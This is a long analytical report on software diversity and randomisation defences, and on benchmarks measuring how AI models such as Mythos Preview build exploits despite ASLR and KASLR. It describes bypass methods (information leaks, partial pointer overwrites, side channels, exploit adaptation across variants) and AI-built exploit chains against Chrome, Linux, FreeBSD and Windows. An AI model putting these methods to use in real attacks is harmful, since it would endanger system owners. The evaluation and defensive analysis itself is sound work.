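The largest library in the browser had 242,873 functions in 92 MB of code. Conti and colleagues calculated that an attacker who already knew the library's starting address would still have to guess 26 bits for each function, or 78 bits for three. They also examined what an attacker could learn by reading the heap, the usual target of leaks in browser exploits. Four of the library's functions contained a rare type of gadget that most such exploits need first, in a form an attacker might locate through the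 heap's tables of functions. The addresses of these four functions never appeared on the heap itself.

Conti and colleagues assumed in this analysis that the attacker could read only the heap. They left out code that the browser compiles from scripts. They also excluded the attack by Snow and colleagues, in which a script reads code page by page, because researchers had demonstrated it only in an academic setting.

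The Tor Project added selfrando to its experimental Linux builds in May 2016 and later to its alpha Linux builds (Tor Project, *Bug 20683*). Selfrando never reached the regular release. A 2018 commit turned it off (Edelstein, 2018, *disable selfrando*), and a year later the project removed it from the build system.

*Remove Selfrando from our build system* (gk, 2019), a ticket by the Tor developer Georg Koppen, gives the reasons for the removal. Koppen, who co-authored the selfrando paper, wrote that browser attackers could get around selfrando with little extra work. It also did not run on every platform and had problems when the browser used several processes, and new compilers and Firefox versions kept breaking the build. He concluded that the gains were "not worth the effort".

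Koppen gave no measurements of the extra work for attackers, but the judgement fits the research on leaks. A browser is one of the worst places to rely on a secret layout, because it runs the attacker's script inside the process that holds the secret. The result may therefore be a poor guide to servers, where an attacker usually has to send each request over a network.

### Embedded and military systems

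Commercial use is harder to document. Two American companies have sold randomisation products. RunSafe Security sells software that shuffles a program's functions at load time on embedded devices, including military ones, and Polyverse sold Linux packages with scrambled layouts. Neither seems to have published independent figures on how often its product stops an attack. Public accounts of DARPA's CFAR programme describe tests on military software but don't list the systems that use the results.

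Embedded devices seem likely to benefit from randomisation, because many run old C code and receive updates late or never. But small devices often run code directly from flash memory, so shuffling it at load time would mean first copying it into scarce working memory. Larsen and colleagues considered it an open question whether such devices could diversify their own software. A manufacturer could instead install a different variant on each device at the factory, but every update would then have to match the device's variant.

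### Measured slowdowns

Most measurements use SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of demanding programs. The first two rows below and the row on code fragments come from the survey by Larsen and colleagues. The figures for inserted NOPs come from *Profile-guided Automated Software Diversity* (Homescu, Neisius and colleagues, 2013), and those for selfrando come from Conti and colleagues.

| Method | Test | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown |
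|---|---|---|---|
| Position-independent code, 32-bit | SPEC CPU2006 | 9% | – |
| Position-independent code, 64-bit | SPEC CPU2006 | 2% | – |
| NOP inserted with 50% probability | SPEC CPU2006 | 8% | About 25% |
| NOP inserted with 30% probability | SPEC CPU2006 | 5% | – |
| NOP inserted with 0–30% probability, using a profile | SPEC CPU2006 | 1% | – |
| Shuffling code fragments at load time | SPEC CPU2006 | 1.2–5% | – |
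| Selfrando, built with Clang | SPEC CPU2006 | 0.37% | About 14% with either compiler |
| Selfrando, built with GCC | SPEC CPU2006 | 0.71% | About 14% with either compiler |
| Selfrando in Tor Browser | Three JavaScript benchmarks | 2.02% | 2.5% |

The tests used different machines and compilers, so small differences between rows mean little. Selfrando's averages on SPEC CPU2006 leave out the programs that ran faster with it.

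Position-independent code is slower on 32-bit Intel processors because the compiler has to reserve one of only a few registers for it. On 64-bit Intel processors, an instruction can refer to data by its distance from the instruction itself, so the compiler doesn't need to reserve a register.

Selfrando's worst case was xalancbmk, a program that processes XML documents and apparently runs fastest when certain functions are close together in memory. After Selfrando shuffled the functions, the processor failed to find the next instruction in its fastest cache 69% more often, and failures in the cache it uses to translate instruction addresses rose by 521%. Conti and colleagues suggested profiling the program to find such groups of functions, then keeping each group together during shuffling.

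Larsen and colleagues cite an estimate that a defence won't be widely adopted if it slows programs by more than 5–10%. Most of the methods in the table stay within that limit, so slowdown alone doesn't explain why so few vendors use them.

### Changing busy code less

A profile records how often each part of a program runs on typical input. Many programs spend about 90% of their time in 10% of their code. A NOP in a loop that runs a million times takes a million times as long in total as one that runs once, but both move the code after them by the same amount. A compiler can therefore avoid most of the slowdown by using a profile to insert fewer NOPs in the busiest code.

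Homescu, Neisius and colleagues set the probability of placing a NOP before an instruction that runs x times to

p(x) = p_max − (p_max − p_min) × log(1 + x) / log(1 + x_max)

where x_max is the count for the busiest instruction. Suppose a program has three instructions that run once, 100 times and 10,000 times, and the probability can range from 0 to 30%. The formula gives them probabilities of 28%, 15% and 0. On average the program then executes about 15 NOPs in each run, compared with 3,030 if every instruction had a 30% chance of getting one. Without the logarithms, the second instruction would have a probability of 29.7%, almost the same as code that never runs.

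Making fewer changes to frequently run code leaves more gadgets intact. In astar, a path-finding program, an average of 59 of 1,362 gadgets survived with the 0–30% setting, compared with 17 when the compiler used 50% everywhere. The difference was smaller in xalancbmk, where 274 of 566,342 gadgets survived with the 0–30% setting, compared with 247 at 50%.

An attacker who wants one exploit for many machines needs gadgets that many variants share. Of the gadgets in xalancbmk, 109,543 appeared in the same place in at least two of 25 variants, but only 44 did so in at least 12. The researchers also used the 0–30% setting to make 25 variants of PHP, a language interpreter that many web servers use, and attacked them with two tools that build code-reuse attacks automatically. No attack built for one variant worked on another, and the surviving gadgets were not enough to build an attack. Neither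 tool could read the victim's memory, so the test does not show whether the variants would resist attackers who can.

### Costs outside the benchmarks

SPEC CPU2006 measures long calculations, so a delay at start-up barely affects its results. Selfrando increased Tor Browser's loading time from 2.05 to 2.40 seconds. The table's figure for code fragments comes from a tool that has to disassemble the program as it loads. According to Conti and colleagues, it processes less than 0.7 MB per second. At that speed, disassembling Tor Browser's largest library would take more than two minutes.

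Benchmarks can also understate memory use. If each process shuffles its own copy of a library, a browser with eight processes could need 736 MB for the code of a 92 MB library. Conti and colleagues measured an increase of about 0.2%, but their benchmark programs had no other process to share code with. After the Tor Project removed selfrando, a commenter called cypherpunks reported in *Remove Selfrando from our build system* (2019) that closing tabs freed much more memory than before. The comment included no figures, and unshared code is only one possible explanation. OpenBSD avoids this duplication by using one layout per boot.

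Giving each user a different file is cheap but awkward. In a 2015 study, Homescu and colleagues estimated that a million Firefox variants would cost as little as $7,020 to build and $103 a day to store, at April 2013 prices, after they had cut build time by 60% by reusing the work that all variants share. But people downloaded Firefox 4 more than 7 million times in its first 24 hours. Building that many copies on demand, at 0.39 hours each, would keep about 114,000 rented machines busy all day. A vendor would have to build most of them in advance, and download networks could no longer cache one file for everyone. Randomising on the user's machine avoids both problems.

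Load-time shuffling leaves signed files intact, but OpenBSD's relinking changes the kernel file, which conflicts with secure boot, where the machine checks the kernel's signature before running it. In a reader comment in *OpenBSD kernel address randomized link*, matthias (2017) suggested signing the separate compiled files and having a trusted boot loader check and link them. OpenBSD has a simpler check, in which a script compares the kernel's hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with a stored one and stops relinking if they don't match. Someone who installs a kernel by hand may therefore have to turn relinking back on, and OpenBSD's developers added instructions for this to the log in 2018.

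The Tor Project also publishes reproducible builds, which let outsiders compile the source code and confirm that the result exactly matches the official file. A vendor of randomised builds could publish the seed with each copy so that its owner could repeat the build. But Conti and colleagues point out that this would verify only that copy, so an attacker could put a back door in one person's copy without anyone else noticing. If everyone downloads the same file and it is shuffled at load time, one check of the file covers all users.

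Incremental updates save bandwidth by sending only the parts of a file that have changed. If a million users each have a different version of the program, the vendor needs a million different updates. It can use each user's seed to make the correct update, but it has to repeat the build for every user each time it updates the program. Larsen and colleagues noted in 2014 that researchers had paid little attention to this problem.

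Diversity can also protect updates themselves. The vendor diversifies each release before making the update, so attackers who compare the old and new versions have to pick the security fix out of many irrelevant changes. In tests by Coppens and others, this slowed programs by 5–30%. It also makes it harder to keep updates small, since more of the file changes.

To keep crash reports readable, selfrando can write a file that maps each function's random address to its original one, and the developers' debugging tool uses this file to restore function names. An attacker who could read the file would know the whole layout. Conti and colleagues accept this risk because an attacker who can read any file on Linux can usually also read the program's memory through a special file.

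Shuffling can also break code that depends on its position. Cryptographic routines in both Firefox and Chromium failed after selfrando moved them, because they mixed data with instructions and needed a particular alignment. In Firefox, the researchers switched to a higher-level version of the routines. In Chromium, they had to preserve the last four bits of every function's address instead of just the last bit, which removed three bits of entropy per function.

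A vendor can test only a few of the possible layouts. A fault that appears in one layout in 100,000 would probably escape testing but affect about ten in a million users. Developers can recreate the layout that failed if they have its seed.

Randomised software is hard to certify. In fields such as aviation, an approval may cover a single build that has been through long testing, and there seems to be no published method for extending that approval to millions of variants. A manufacturer could certify 16 variants separately, but that would take 16 times the testing and add only four bits of entropy.

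### What the same effort could buy elsewhere

A team that maintains a diversifying compiler could instead spend that time on other defences. Most of these can be used alongside diversity, but they act on different parts of an attack.

| Defence | What it does | How it combines with diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Remove most memory-corruption flaws | Less remains for a random layout to protect |
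| Control-flow integrity | Blocks jumps to unexpected places | Well, since an attacker must find targets that are both permitted and useful |
| Memory tagging | Blocks many uses of a memory-corruption flaw, with some probability | Well, since an attacker may have to guess both the tag and the layout |
| Reduced attack surface | Puts flaws out of reach | Well, and removing code also removes gadgets |
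| Faster patching | Removes known flaws | Well, if all users can install the same update |
| Artificial diversity | Usually hides information | – |

Memory-safe languages such as Rust automatically check that a program stays within its own data, so they address the cause of most attacks that a random layout is meant to stop. They do not prevent logic errors, and programmers can switch off some of the checks where they need to. The main obstacle to adopting these languages is the amount of existing C and C++ code. Firefox alone had more than 20 million lines of code in 2016, according to Conti and colleagues. Developers have to rewrite existing code in a memory-safe language piece by piece, while a compiler can diversify all of it at once.

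Control-flow integrity doesn't depend on a secret, but its checks are often too permissive. Conti and colleagues note that attackers can use their own copy of the program to plan a chain of permitted jumps in advance. Shuffling the code makes that preparation less useful, and an attacker who gets past the shuffling is still limited to the jumps the checks permit.

Memory tagging needs support from the processor. In ARM's version, each 16-byte piece of memory has a four-bit tag, and each pointer carries the tag of the memory it should refer to. The processor reports an error if the two tags differ. The tag normally changes when a program frees memory and uses it again, so an old pointer has roughly a 1 in 16 chance of still matching. An attacker would therefore get past the check on about 62,500 of a million machines, far more than with a 16-bit layout. But a failed attempt stops at the instruction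 that misused the pointer, so its crash report makes the flaw much easier to locate. Apple began using a form of tagging in its 2025 iPhones.

Reducing the attack surface means removing or blocking code that a particular installation doesn't need. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, describes how Anthropic used its AI models to map which code an attacker could reach and find parts to cut off. Rohlf argues that fixing flaws one at a time scales poorly, because fixing one reveals nothing about the rest. Cutting off code makes even unknown flaws harder to exploit. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports that the models flagged 493 issues in 25 open-source projects, and quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who calls attack surface reduction "the one thing that reliably works".

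The number of issues doesn't measure how many attacks the changes would have stopped, and Anthropic has an interest in promoting its models. Still, the method has a clear advantage over a random layout. If nobody can reach the invoice page from outside, its missing permission check does no harm, whereas every diversified copy would still show the wrong invoice. The method doesn't help with code that users need, because that code has to stay reachable.

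Patching is the most direct way to fix a known flaw. Everyone the FBI identified through the 2013 Firefox exploit could have avoided it by updating, while selfrando would only have forced the FBI to adapt the exploit. Randomisation is most useful before a patch exists, and on machines that will not get one for months. A scheme that delays updates by giving every user a different file could do more harm than good, which is another reason to prefer shuffling at load time.

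## How well do AI systems break randomised software today?

AI models became much better at attacking software during 2026. The best models can now write exploits that work with ASLR or KASLR switched on, though they still fail often. In the closest thing to a controlled test, two leading models lost most of their successes when researchers turned on the standard defences. Most of the evidence concerns ASLR and KASLR rather than fine-grained randomisation.

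### Remote attacks on FreeBSD and Linux

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, but at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers because it was so good at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a month of tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the model in an isolated container with a program and its source code, asked it in about a paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

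The model's best-known result was a remote takeover of FreeBSD. It found a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the file-sharing server, which runs inside the kernel, and wrote an exploit that gives anyone who can reach the server full administrator (root) rights. Nobody helped it after the first request. The exploit is a code-reuse attack that chains 20 gadgets. FreeBSD has no KASLR, so the model needed no information leak to locate the gadgets.

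The exploit did need one other secret, a valid identifier, because the server ignores requests without one. An attacker can create an identifier only by knowing a machine number and the time the machine started. Trying every possibility could have taken 2^32 guesses, but the model found that the server would disclose most of this information to anyone who asked, which left only a few guesses.

On Linux, the model found many kernel flaws that let an attacker write outside the permitted memory, and an attacker could trigger many of them over a network. But after several thousand scans of the code, it had produced no working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layers of defence.

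Linux has KASLR and FreeBSD doesn't, but the two systems differed in other ways that could also explain the results. FreeBSD's compiler settings add a stack canary only to functions that contain an array of characters. The vulnerable function used an array of integers, so it had no canary, and the overflow could reach the return address undetected. The flaws also differed. The FreeBSD one let an attacker write up to 304 bytes onto the stack, an unusually large amount, and some of the Linux flaws may have been hard to exploit at any address. Isolating the effect of KASLR would require attacking the same flaw in the same kernel with and without random addresses.

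### Local attacks on Linux

Mythos Preview did much better at privilege escalation, where it started with an ordinary account on the Linux machine and only had to gain root access. Carlini and colleagues had nearly a dozen examples in which the model did this by chaining together two, three or four flaws.

KASLR is one reason the model had to chain flaws together. In some chains, it used one flaw to learn where the kernel was in memory, then another to write to it. It also found a case where, by design, the kernel gives ordinary programs one of its own pointers, which defeats KASLR without any memory corruption.

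The researchers also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Carlini and colleagues explain two of the exploits in detail, and randomisation mattered in only one.

That exploit began with a flaw that revealed a single byte of freed memory. The model developed this into a way of reading kernel memory one byte at a time. It defeated KASLR by using eight reads to get a code pointer from a table that Linux keeps at a fixed address. It still needed the address of the exploit's own data, because Linux places dynamic memory at a separate random position. The model found that address in a pointer on the kernel's stack, then used a second flaw to take control. Each random position added steps to the attack but didn't stop it, because the model could keep reading memory.

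The other exploit used a flaw that changes single bits at a known distance from a piece of the attacker's data. The model used this flaw to make a protected system file writable. The exploit never needed a kernel address, so KASLR did not stop it. It took half a day and cost less than $1,000 in usage fees. Both exploits depend on a network-administration permission that most hardened machines do not grant.

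Carlini and colleagues expect some defences to become much weaker because a model can do tedious work quickly, but they count KASLR among the "hard barriers" that remain important. Their results support this only in part, because KASLR is a hard barrier only for an attacker who can't find a leak, and the model repeatedly found leaks on local Linux systems.

Less capable models still needed a lot of help. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), published a week after the Mythos announcement, describes how a security researcher used Claude Opus to attack the copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. That copy was nine major versions out of date. Getting a working exploit took a week, $2,283 in usage fees, and about 20 hours of the researcher's time, spent getting the model out of dead ends.

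### The same flaws with defences off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much standard defences help. It uses 898 real flaws that developers had already patched: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel. An AI agent received the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent then had two hours to build an exploit and use it to fetch a secret value that only privileged code could read. It succeeded only if it used the intended flaw.

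Wang and colleagues first ran seven models with the defences off, then repeated every successful task with the defences on. The table shows the number of successes for each of the three best models with the defences off and on.

| Target | Defences switched on | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | ASLR for all modules, stack canaries | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 | 38 → 2 |
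| V8 | ASLR, V8's memory sandbox | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 | 15 → 0 |
| Linux kernel | KASLR, limits on access to risky kernel features | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 1 → 1 |
| Total | | 157 → 45 | 120 → 21 | 54 → 3 |

With the defences on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept 18%. The other four models succeeded 38 times in total with the defences off and never with them on.

These figures don't isolate the effect of randomisation, because the researchers turned on all the defences for each target together. In V8, for example, much of the drop may come from the sandbox, which confines a corrupted object to one region of memory. The benchmark has a switch for each defence, so a further run could separate their effects.

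The comparison probably also exaggerates the effect of the defences. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task half the time. If researchers repeat only the tasks it solved, it will fail about half of them even if nothing has changed. The researchers did not retry tasks that the model first failed, perhaps through bad luck, so new successes could not offset these failures. Repeating the solved tasks with the defences still off would show how much of the drop was due to chance.

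The agents got past ASLR by overwriting part of a pointer or by guessing a few low bits. They used side channels against KASLR, or changed text settings stored in the kernel's data. Human attackers had already published all of these methods, so the agents had to recognise which one suited the flaw rather than invent a new one.

ASLR helped stop one of GPT-5.4's attacks. The model started from a V8 flaw that crashed only a debugging version of the engine and developed it into an exploit that ran its own code on the normal version. The exploit failed when Wang and colleagues turned the defences back on. ASLR kept the model from reliably calculating the addresses it needed, and the sandboxes blocked two later steps.

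The defences also make each exploit more expensive. With the defences off, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, including failures. That is about $31,000 for the whole benchmark, or $259 for each of the 120 exploits it produced. If a full run with the defences on had cost the same and produced only the 21 exploits that survived, each would have cost about $1,500, or about six times as much. That would be a useful increase, but exploits would still be cheap.

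A two-hour limit also favours the defender. When the researchers allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after the second hour. Safety filters, however, would hinder an attacker who used these models through their ordinary public services. With OpenAI's filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

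### Exploits that have to work on several layouts

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, another benchmark from May. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to reach five levels of control over the engine. To check the higher levels, the benchmark runs the exploit several times with different random heap layouts, so a model can't pass them by finding the right addresses for one layout and writing them into its exploit.

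Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process with 21 of the 41 flaws, counting its best attempt on each. No other model did so with the standard set-up, though one succeeded with two flaws using its developer's own tools.

Like the script by Snow and colleagues, these exploits had to locate what they needed in each new layout as they ran. However, ExploitBench changes only where objects are on the heap, and every copy of V8 has the same instructions in the same order.

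The exploits can also be more reliable than human-written ones. For one 2023 flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Its exploit used an approach that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's designers, had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. A more reliable exploit also causes fewer crashes for a defender to notice.

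### From Windows patches to working exploits

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly models could turn a new patch into an attack on people who hadn't installed it. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. For each flaw, the model received what any attacker could get on the day of the patch: the program files from before and after it, an automatic comparison of the two, and Microsoft's short public description. It had no source code and worked from an account with few rights on a live Windows Server 2025 machine.

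Mythos Preview crashed the kernel with 18 of the flaws and turned eight of them into full exploit chains that gave the account complete control of the machine. The chains cost $15,700 in usage fees, or just under $2,000 each. A grading program then recompiled each exploit and ran it on a fresh virtual machine, so the exploit couldn't rely on anything specific to the machine where the model had developed it. If the fresh machine had started up separately, its kernel would also have been at a new random position.

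The newer public model Opus 4.8 failed to complete an exploit chain, but KASLR was not the obstacle. In several trials it could read and write kernel memory freely and had found a leak that revealed the kernel's position, so it had every part it needed but could not combine them. For a model at this level, finding the layout seems to have been easier than planning the rest of the attack.

The study also included 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which the researchers ran outside the browser. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two working exploits.

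Xiao and colleagues then set an easier task, in which each model made 50 attempts to trigger each of 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws every time, but its success on the others varied from run to run. Even a very strong model can therefore fail at something it has done before, so ExploitGym's single repeat is hard to interpret.

### Five chains in October

By autumn Anthropic had a stronger, unreleased model. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes five attacks that the model had built over the previous few months. The details in the table are from The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux Exploits* (2026).

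| Target | What the attack does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on macOS | Runs the attacker's code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | The victim opens a web page |
| Safari | Reads data from other sites where the victim is logged in | The victim opens a web page |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone and connects by USB |
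| Windows | Crashes a server, and can keep it down by repeating the attack | The server accepts HTTP/3 web requests |
| Linux | Runs commands as root over the network | The server accepts multipath TCP connections |

Anthropic said the model needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". It did not say what people had done at each step.

The Chrome attack used four flaws in turn. The first two corrupted memory in V8 and took over the process that displays the web page. A sandbox limits what that process can reach, so the attack also had to take over the more privileged browser process outside it. The third flaw let the attack read memory and learn the browser process's layout, and the fourth gave it control of that process. Randomisation therefore made the model find and exploit one more flaw, but did not prevent the attack. A test page opened the Calculator program on an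 ordinary Mac within seconds of loading.

The Linux attack is the clearest change since April, when Mythos Preview failed to exploit any of the remote flaws it found. According to KIberblick's *Claude findet Root-Lücke im Linux-Netzwerkstack* (2026), the new model exploited a flaw that had been in the kernel since 2015. The flaw is a race condition, so the attack works only if two operations overlap in the right way. A failed attempt only drops the connection and the server keeps running, so an attacker can retry as often as necessary. In Anthropic's test, the attack took 48 minutes to obtain a kernel pointer and another five to gain control.

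An attacker needs a kernel pointer to work out where KASLR has put the kernel, so randomisation probably accounts for a good part of those 48 minutes, which were about 90% of the attack's total time. The delay would do little to protect a real server, which may not restart for weeks. A monitor that counts crashes would not detect the failed attempts.

Re-randomisation might have helped here. The exploit took up to five minutes to use the pointer, so if the kernel had moved everything every minute, the pointer would probably have been out of date by then. An attacker who knew this would try to shorten the delay, and nobody has shown how short it could be.

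Red Hat, which makes a widely used version of Linux, was more cautious about the flaw, saying that reliable control requires precise manipulation of kernel memory and that crashes are more likely. But many servers meet the attack's main condition without their owners knowing, because programs written in recent versions of the Go language accept multipath TCP (MPTCP) connections by default on Linux. Go's security team also warned that the flaw itself is "not specific to MPTCP".

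The Linux developers had published a fix by 15 October, but the flaw became an N-day for many users. On 31 October, Debian users could install a fixed kernel, but every supported version of Ubuntu was still vulnerable and Red Hat had not yet listed a fix.

Both the model and the flaw changed between April and October, so it is hard to say what made the difference. Still, the April result was not a reliable sign that Linux's defences would hold against AI, since they failed within about six months.

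### Flaws that don't involve a memory layout

The same models are good at finding mistakes in a program's logic, and a random layout doesn't affect those mistakes. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found several ways to log in to web applications without a password, and other ways for a stranger to become an administrator.

Cheng and colleagues measured this ability with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. They took 12 contracts that thieves had exploited in cases reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview, given eight tries at each contract, exploited all 12 in a simulation and took $35 million in total. The next-best model took about $20 million. These attacks call the contract's own functions in ways its programmers didn't foresee.

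### Tests against finer randomisation

In April Carlini and colleagues also used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in OpenBSD, which relinks its kernel in a new order at every boot. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000. The most serious of several dozen findings was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. This result is not evidence for or against relinking, because the flaw makes the kernel write through a null pointer, which would crash it whatever order it was linked in.

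Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt*, the blog of a team that uses AI to research vulnerabilities, lists a later attack, dated 16 October 2026, that gains root through a 37-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's kernel. So relinking the kernel in a random order does not protect it from every such flaw. We can't tell from one success how much extra work the random order caused, or whether the attack depended on the order at all.

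ExploitGym and ExploitBench leave this question open as well. ExploitGym moves whole modules or the kernel, and ExploitBench varies the heap. Neither shuffles functions, changes instructions or makes the code unreadable. The model also has the same build of the program that its target runs, so the tests don't measure what happens when every victim has a different build.

Mythos Preview often found leaks, so shuffling functions alone would probably not stop it wherever it could read the code. Snow and colleagues' script got around shuffled code in 2013 without AI. Execute-only memory and decoy pointers would be a harder test.

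These studies also count how many flaws a model can exploit, rather than how much extra work each new variant of the same program takes. They mostly measure D and the first A in the cost formula. A benchmark could measure the extra work by having a model exploit one variant, then recording the time and fees it needs to exploit the second, tenth and hundredth variants.

In the Windows study, Xiao and colleagues gave the models an exact comparison of the old and new files. They did not test unique binaries or diversified updates, which are meant to make that comparison harder. A model that reads machine code quickly might still find the repair despite these defences.

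## Does diversity still limit attacks at scale when exploits are cheap?

Diversity can still limit attacks when exploits are easy to produce, because its value depends mainly on how much work it takes to adapt a working exploit to each new variant. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much work this takes when AI models do it.

### The cost of each further variant

A simpler version of the earlier cost formula is enough here:

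total cost = F + k × a

Suppose an attacker wants to reach *k* variants of a program. The first exploit costs *F*, including finding the flaw, and adapting it to each variant costs *a*. Let *F* be $2,000, roughly what each of Mythos Preview's Windows exploit chains cost, and suppose there are 10,000 variants.

| Cost of adapting to each variant | Total cost | Share of the total due to diversity |
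|---|---|---|
| $50 | $502,000 | 99.6% |
| 10 cents | $3,000 | 33% |
| Nothing | $2,000 | 0% |

The values of a are only illustrations. But they show that the same 10,000 variants can be a serious obstacle or a minor expense.

Once attackers have paid F, attacking another variant is worthwhile whenever it brings in more than a. Suppose each machine has its own variant and is worth $1 to the attacker. If adapting the exploit costs $50, the attacker loses $49 on every machine, so a mass attack isn't worthwhile. If it costs 10 cents, the attacker makes $7,000 after paying for the first exploit. If 100 machines share each variant, even a $50 adaptation is profitable, because it brings in $100. A defender should therefore prefer one variant per machine to a few variants shared by many machines.

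Diversity does much less to protect a single valuable target. If breaking into one company is worth $1 million to attackers, an extra $50 in costs won't deter them.

The defender has to pay for the variants too. At the 9 cents per build that Franz estimated in 2010, 10,000 variants would cost $900. That is a bargain if the variants add $500,000 to the attacker's costs, but not if they add $1,000.

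Attackers can bring *a*, the cost of adapting an exploit to each variant, close to zero without AI. A script that Snow and colleagues wrote in 2013 used each victim's own processor to read its memory and build a suitable attack. If finding a leak and writing such a script adds another $2,000 to *F*, the total is $4,000 for any number of variants. This is cheaper than adapting by hand at $50 per variant once there are more than 40 variants, and cheaper than adapting at 10 cents per variant once there are more than 20,000. AI may therefore weaken diversity more by finding leaks than by adapting exploits one at a time.

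### Cheap, fast and parallel adaptation

Carlini and colleagues note that the two exploits they explain in detail would probably break "for boring reasons" if the Linux kernel were recompiled with different settings. One of them used several distances fixed when the kernel was compiled, such as the distance from the start of the kernel to a particular function. Those distances would be wrong in a kernel with shuffled functions.

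This is evidence that variants break exploits, but also that repairing the exploits may be easy. Anyone with a copy of the new kernel can look up the new distances, and a model can do this tedious work quickly. The exploit already handled one such difference. The compiler's choice of register affected where a pointer the exploit needed was on the stack, so the exploit searched a short stretch of the stack for a value of the right form.

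A model can also check its own repairs to an exploit. *Rising From the Ashes* points out that writing an exploit is hard, but testing whether it works is usually easy and gives a clear result. An agent with a copy of the variant can therefore keep trying until an exploit works.

Agents can also work in parallel. If adapting an exploit to each variant takes ten minutes (an invented figure), one person working without a break would need 69 days for 10,000 variants. A thousand agents would finish in 100 minutes, probably before the vendor could release a patch.

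Recent attacks have moved at about this pace. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, described criminals who carried out a mass exploitation campaign in six hours, according to ITPro's *we can assume that all threat actors are using ai*. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports another case involving two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers. Security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Three days later, the security firm GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, apparently with exploits written with AI's help. In one break-in, the attackers took control of the victim's whole Windows network within minutes.

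These cases are evidence of speed, but not of the value of *a*. As far as is known, the victims ran ordinary copies of the software, so one exploit could work on many of them without changes.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues call KASLR a hard barrier, as opposed to friction, which makes an attack tedious but not impossible and so may do little against AI. Their other example of a hard barrier is W^X, the rule that no page of memory may be both writable and executable.

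KASLR depends entirely on keeping the kernel's location in memory secret, whereas W^X, while it is enforced, stops even an attacker who knows everything about the machine from running injected data as code.

If the kernel loads at a uniformly random position in memory and the attacker sees nothing that depends on that position, the best AI model has the same chance of guessing it as a simple script. On Linux, that chance is 1 in 512. That does little to stop a mass attack, because one guess at each of 100,000 machines would be right on about 195 of them. Adding random bits would lower the chance of a correct guess for every attacker.

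Unlike guessing the layout, finding a leak involves searching through code, which AI models are good at. AI therefore makes leaks easier to find but doesn't change the number of guesses needed. An attacker can choose whichever method takes less effort, so KASLR is a hard barrier only where no leak is within the attacker's reach.

The same test applies to fine-grained and per-machine variants.

| What the attacker has | What the variant adds | Type of defence |
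|---|---|---|
| A copy of the target's exact variant | The work of looking up new addresses | Friction |
| No copy, but a way to read the target's code | The work of writing a program that searches memory, which can then be used on every variant | Friction, paid mostly once |
| No copy, and a way to read data but not code | The need to attack without knowing where the gadgets are | A barrier to some attacks |
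| No copy and no leak | The need to guess | A hard barrier, if there are enough random bits |

Whether a method blocks attackers or only slows them down can therefore depend on the setting. Randomising the layout of the kernel's data structures only slows attackers down if everyone installs the same build, but it may block them if each machine has its own build.

### When the attacker has no copy to practise on

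The models in the published tests could practise on a copy of the program. Mythos Preview doesn't need the source code, because it can reconstruct plausible source from a compiled program and search both for flaws. Carlini and colleagues say this method has found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Keeping the source secret is therefore weak protection if the attacker can get the program file.

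If every machine runs a unique variant, an attacker may not have the target's file. The attacker can still find the flaw in another copy, but has to test the adapted exploit on the target itself. Testing is then no longer easy, because every test is an attack on a live system. Franz's plan depended on the attacker not having the target's file, and he wrote that there must be no way for an attacker to find out which variant a given machine is running.

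The protection is incomplete, since Bittau and colleagues broke into a server without a copy of its program. But most failed attempts leave traces. Riley writes that autonomous attack frameworks currently leave a "noisy forensic trail", which makes them easier to detect.

Suppose an attacker needs ten failed attempts for each variant, and each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading someone to the flaw (both figures are invented). Defenders would find the flaw after 1,000 failures on average, when the attacker had reached only about 100 machines. The attacker could lose an exploit that would have worked on thousands more machines. The cost formula leaves out this loss, and a cheaper model doesn't reduce it. However, some failed attacks are hard to notice. When Anthropic's remote attack on Linux failed, it only dropped a connection.

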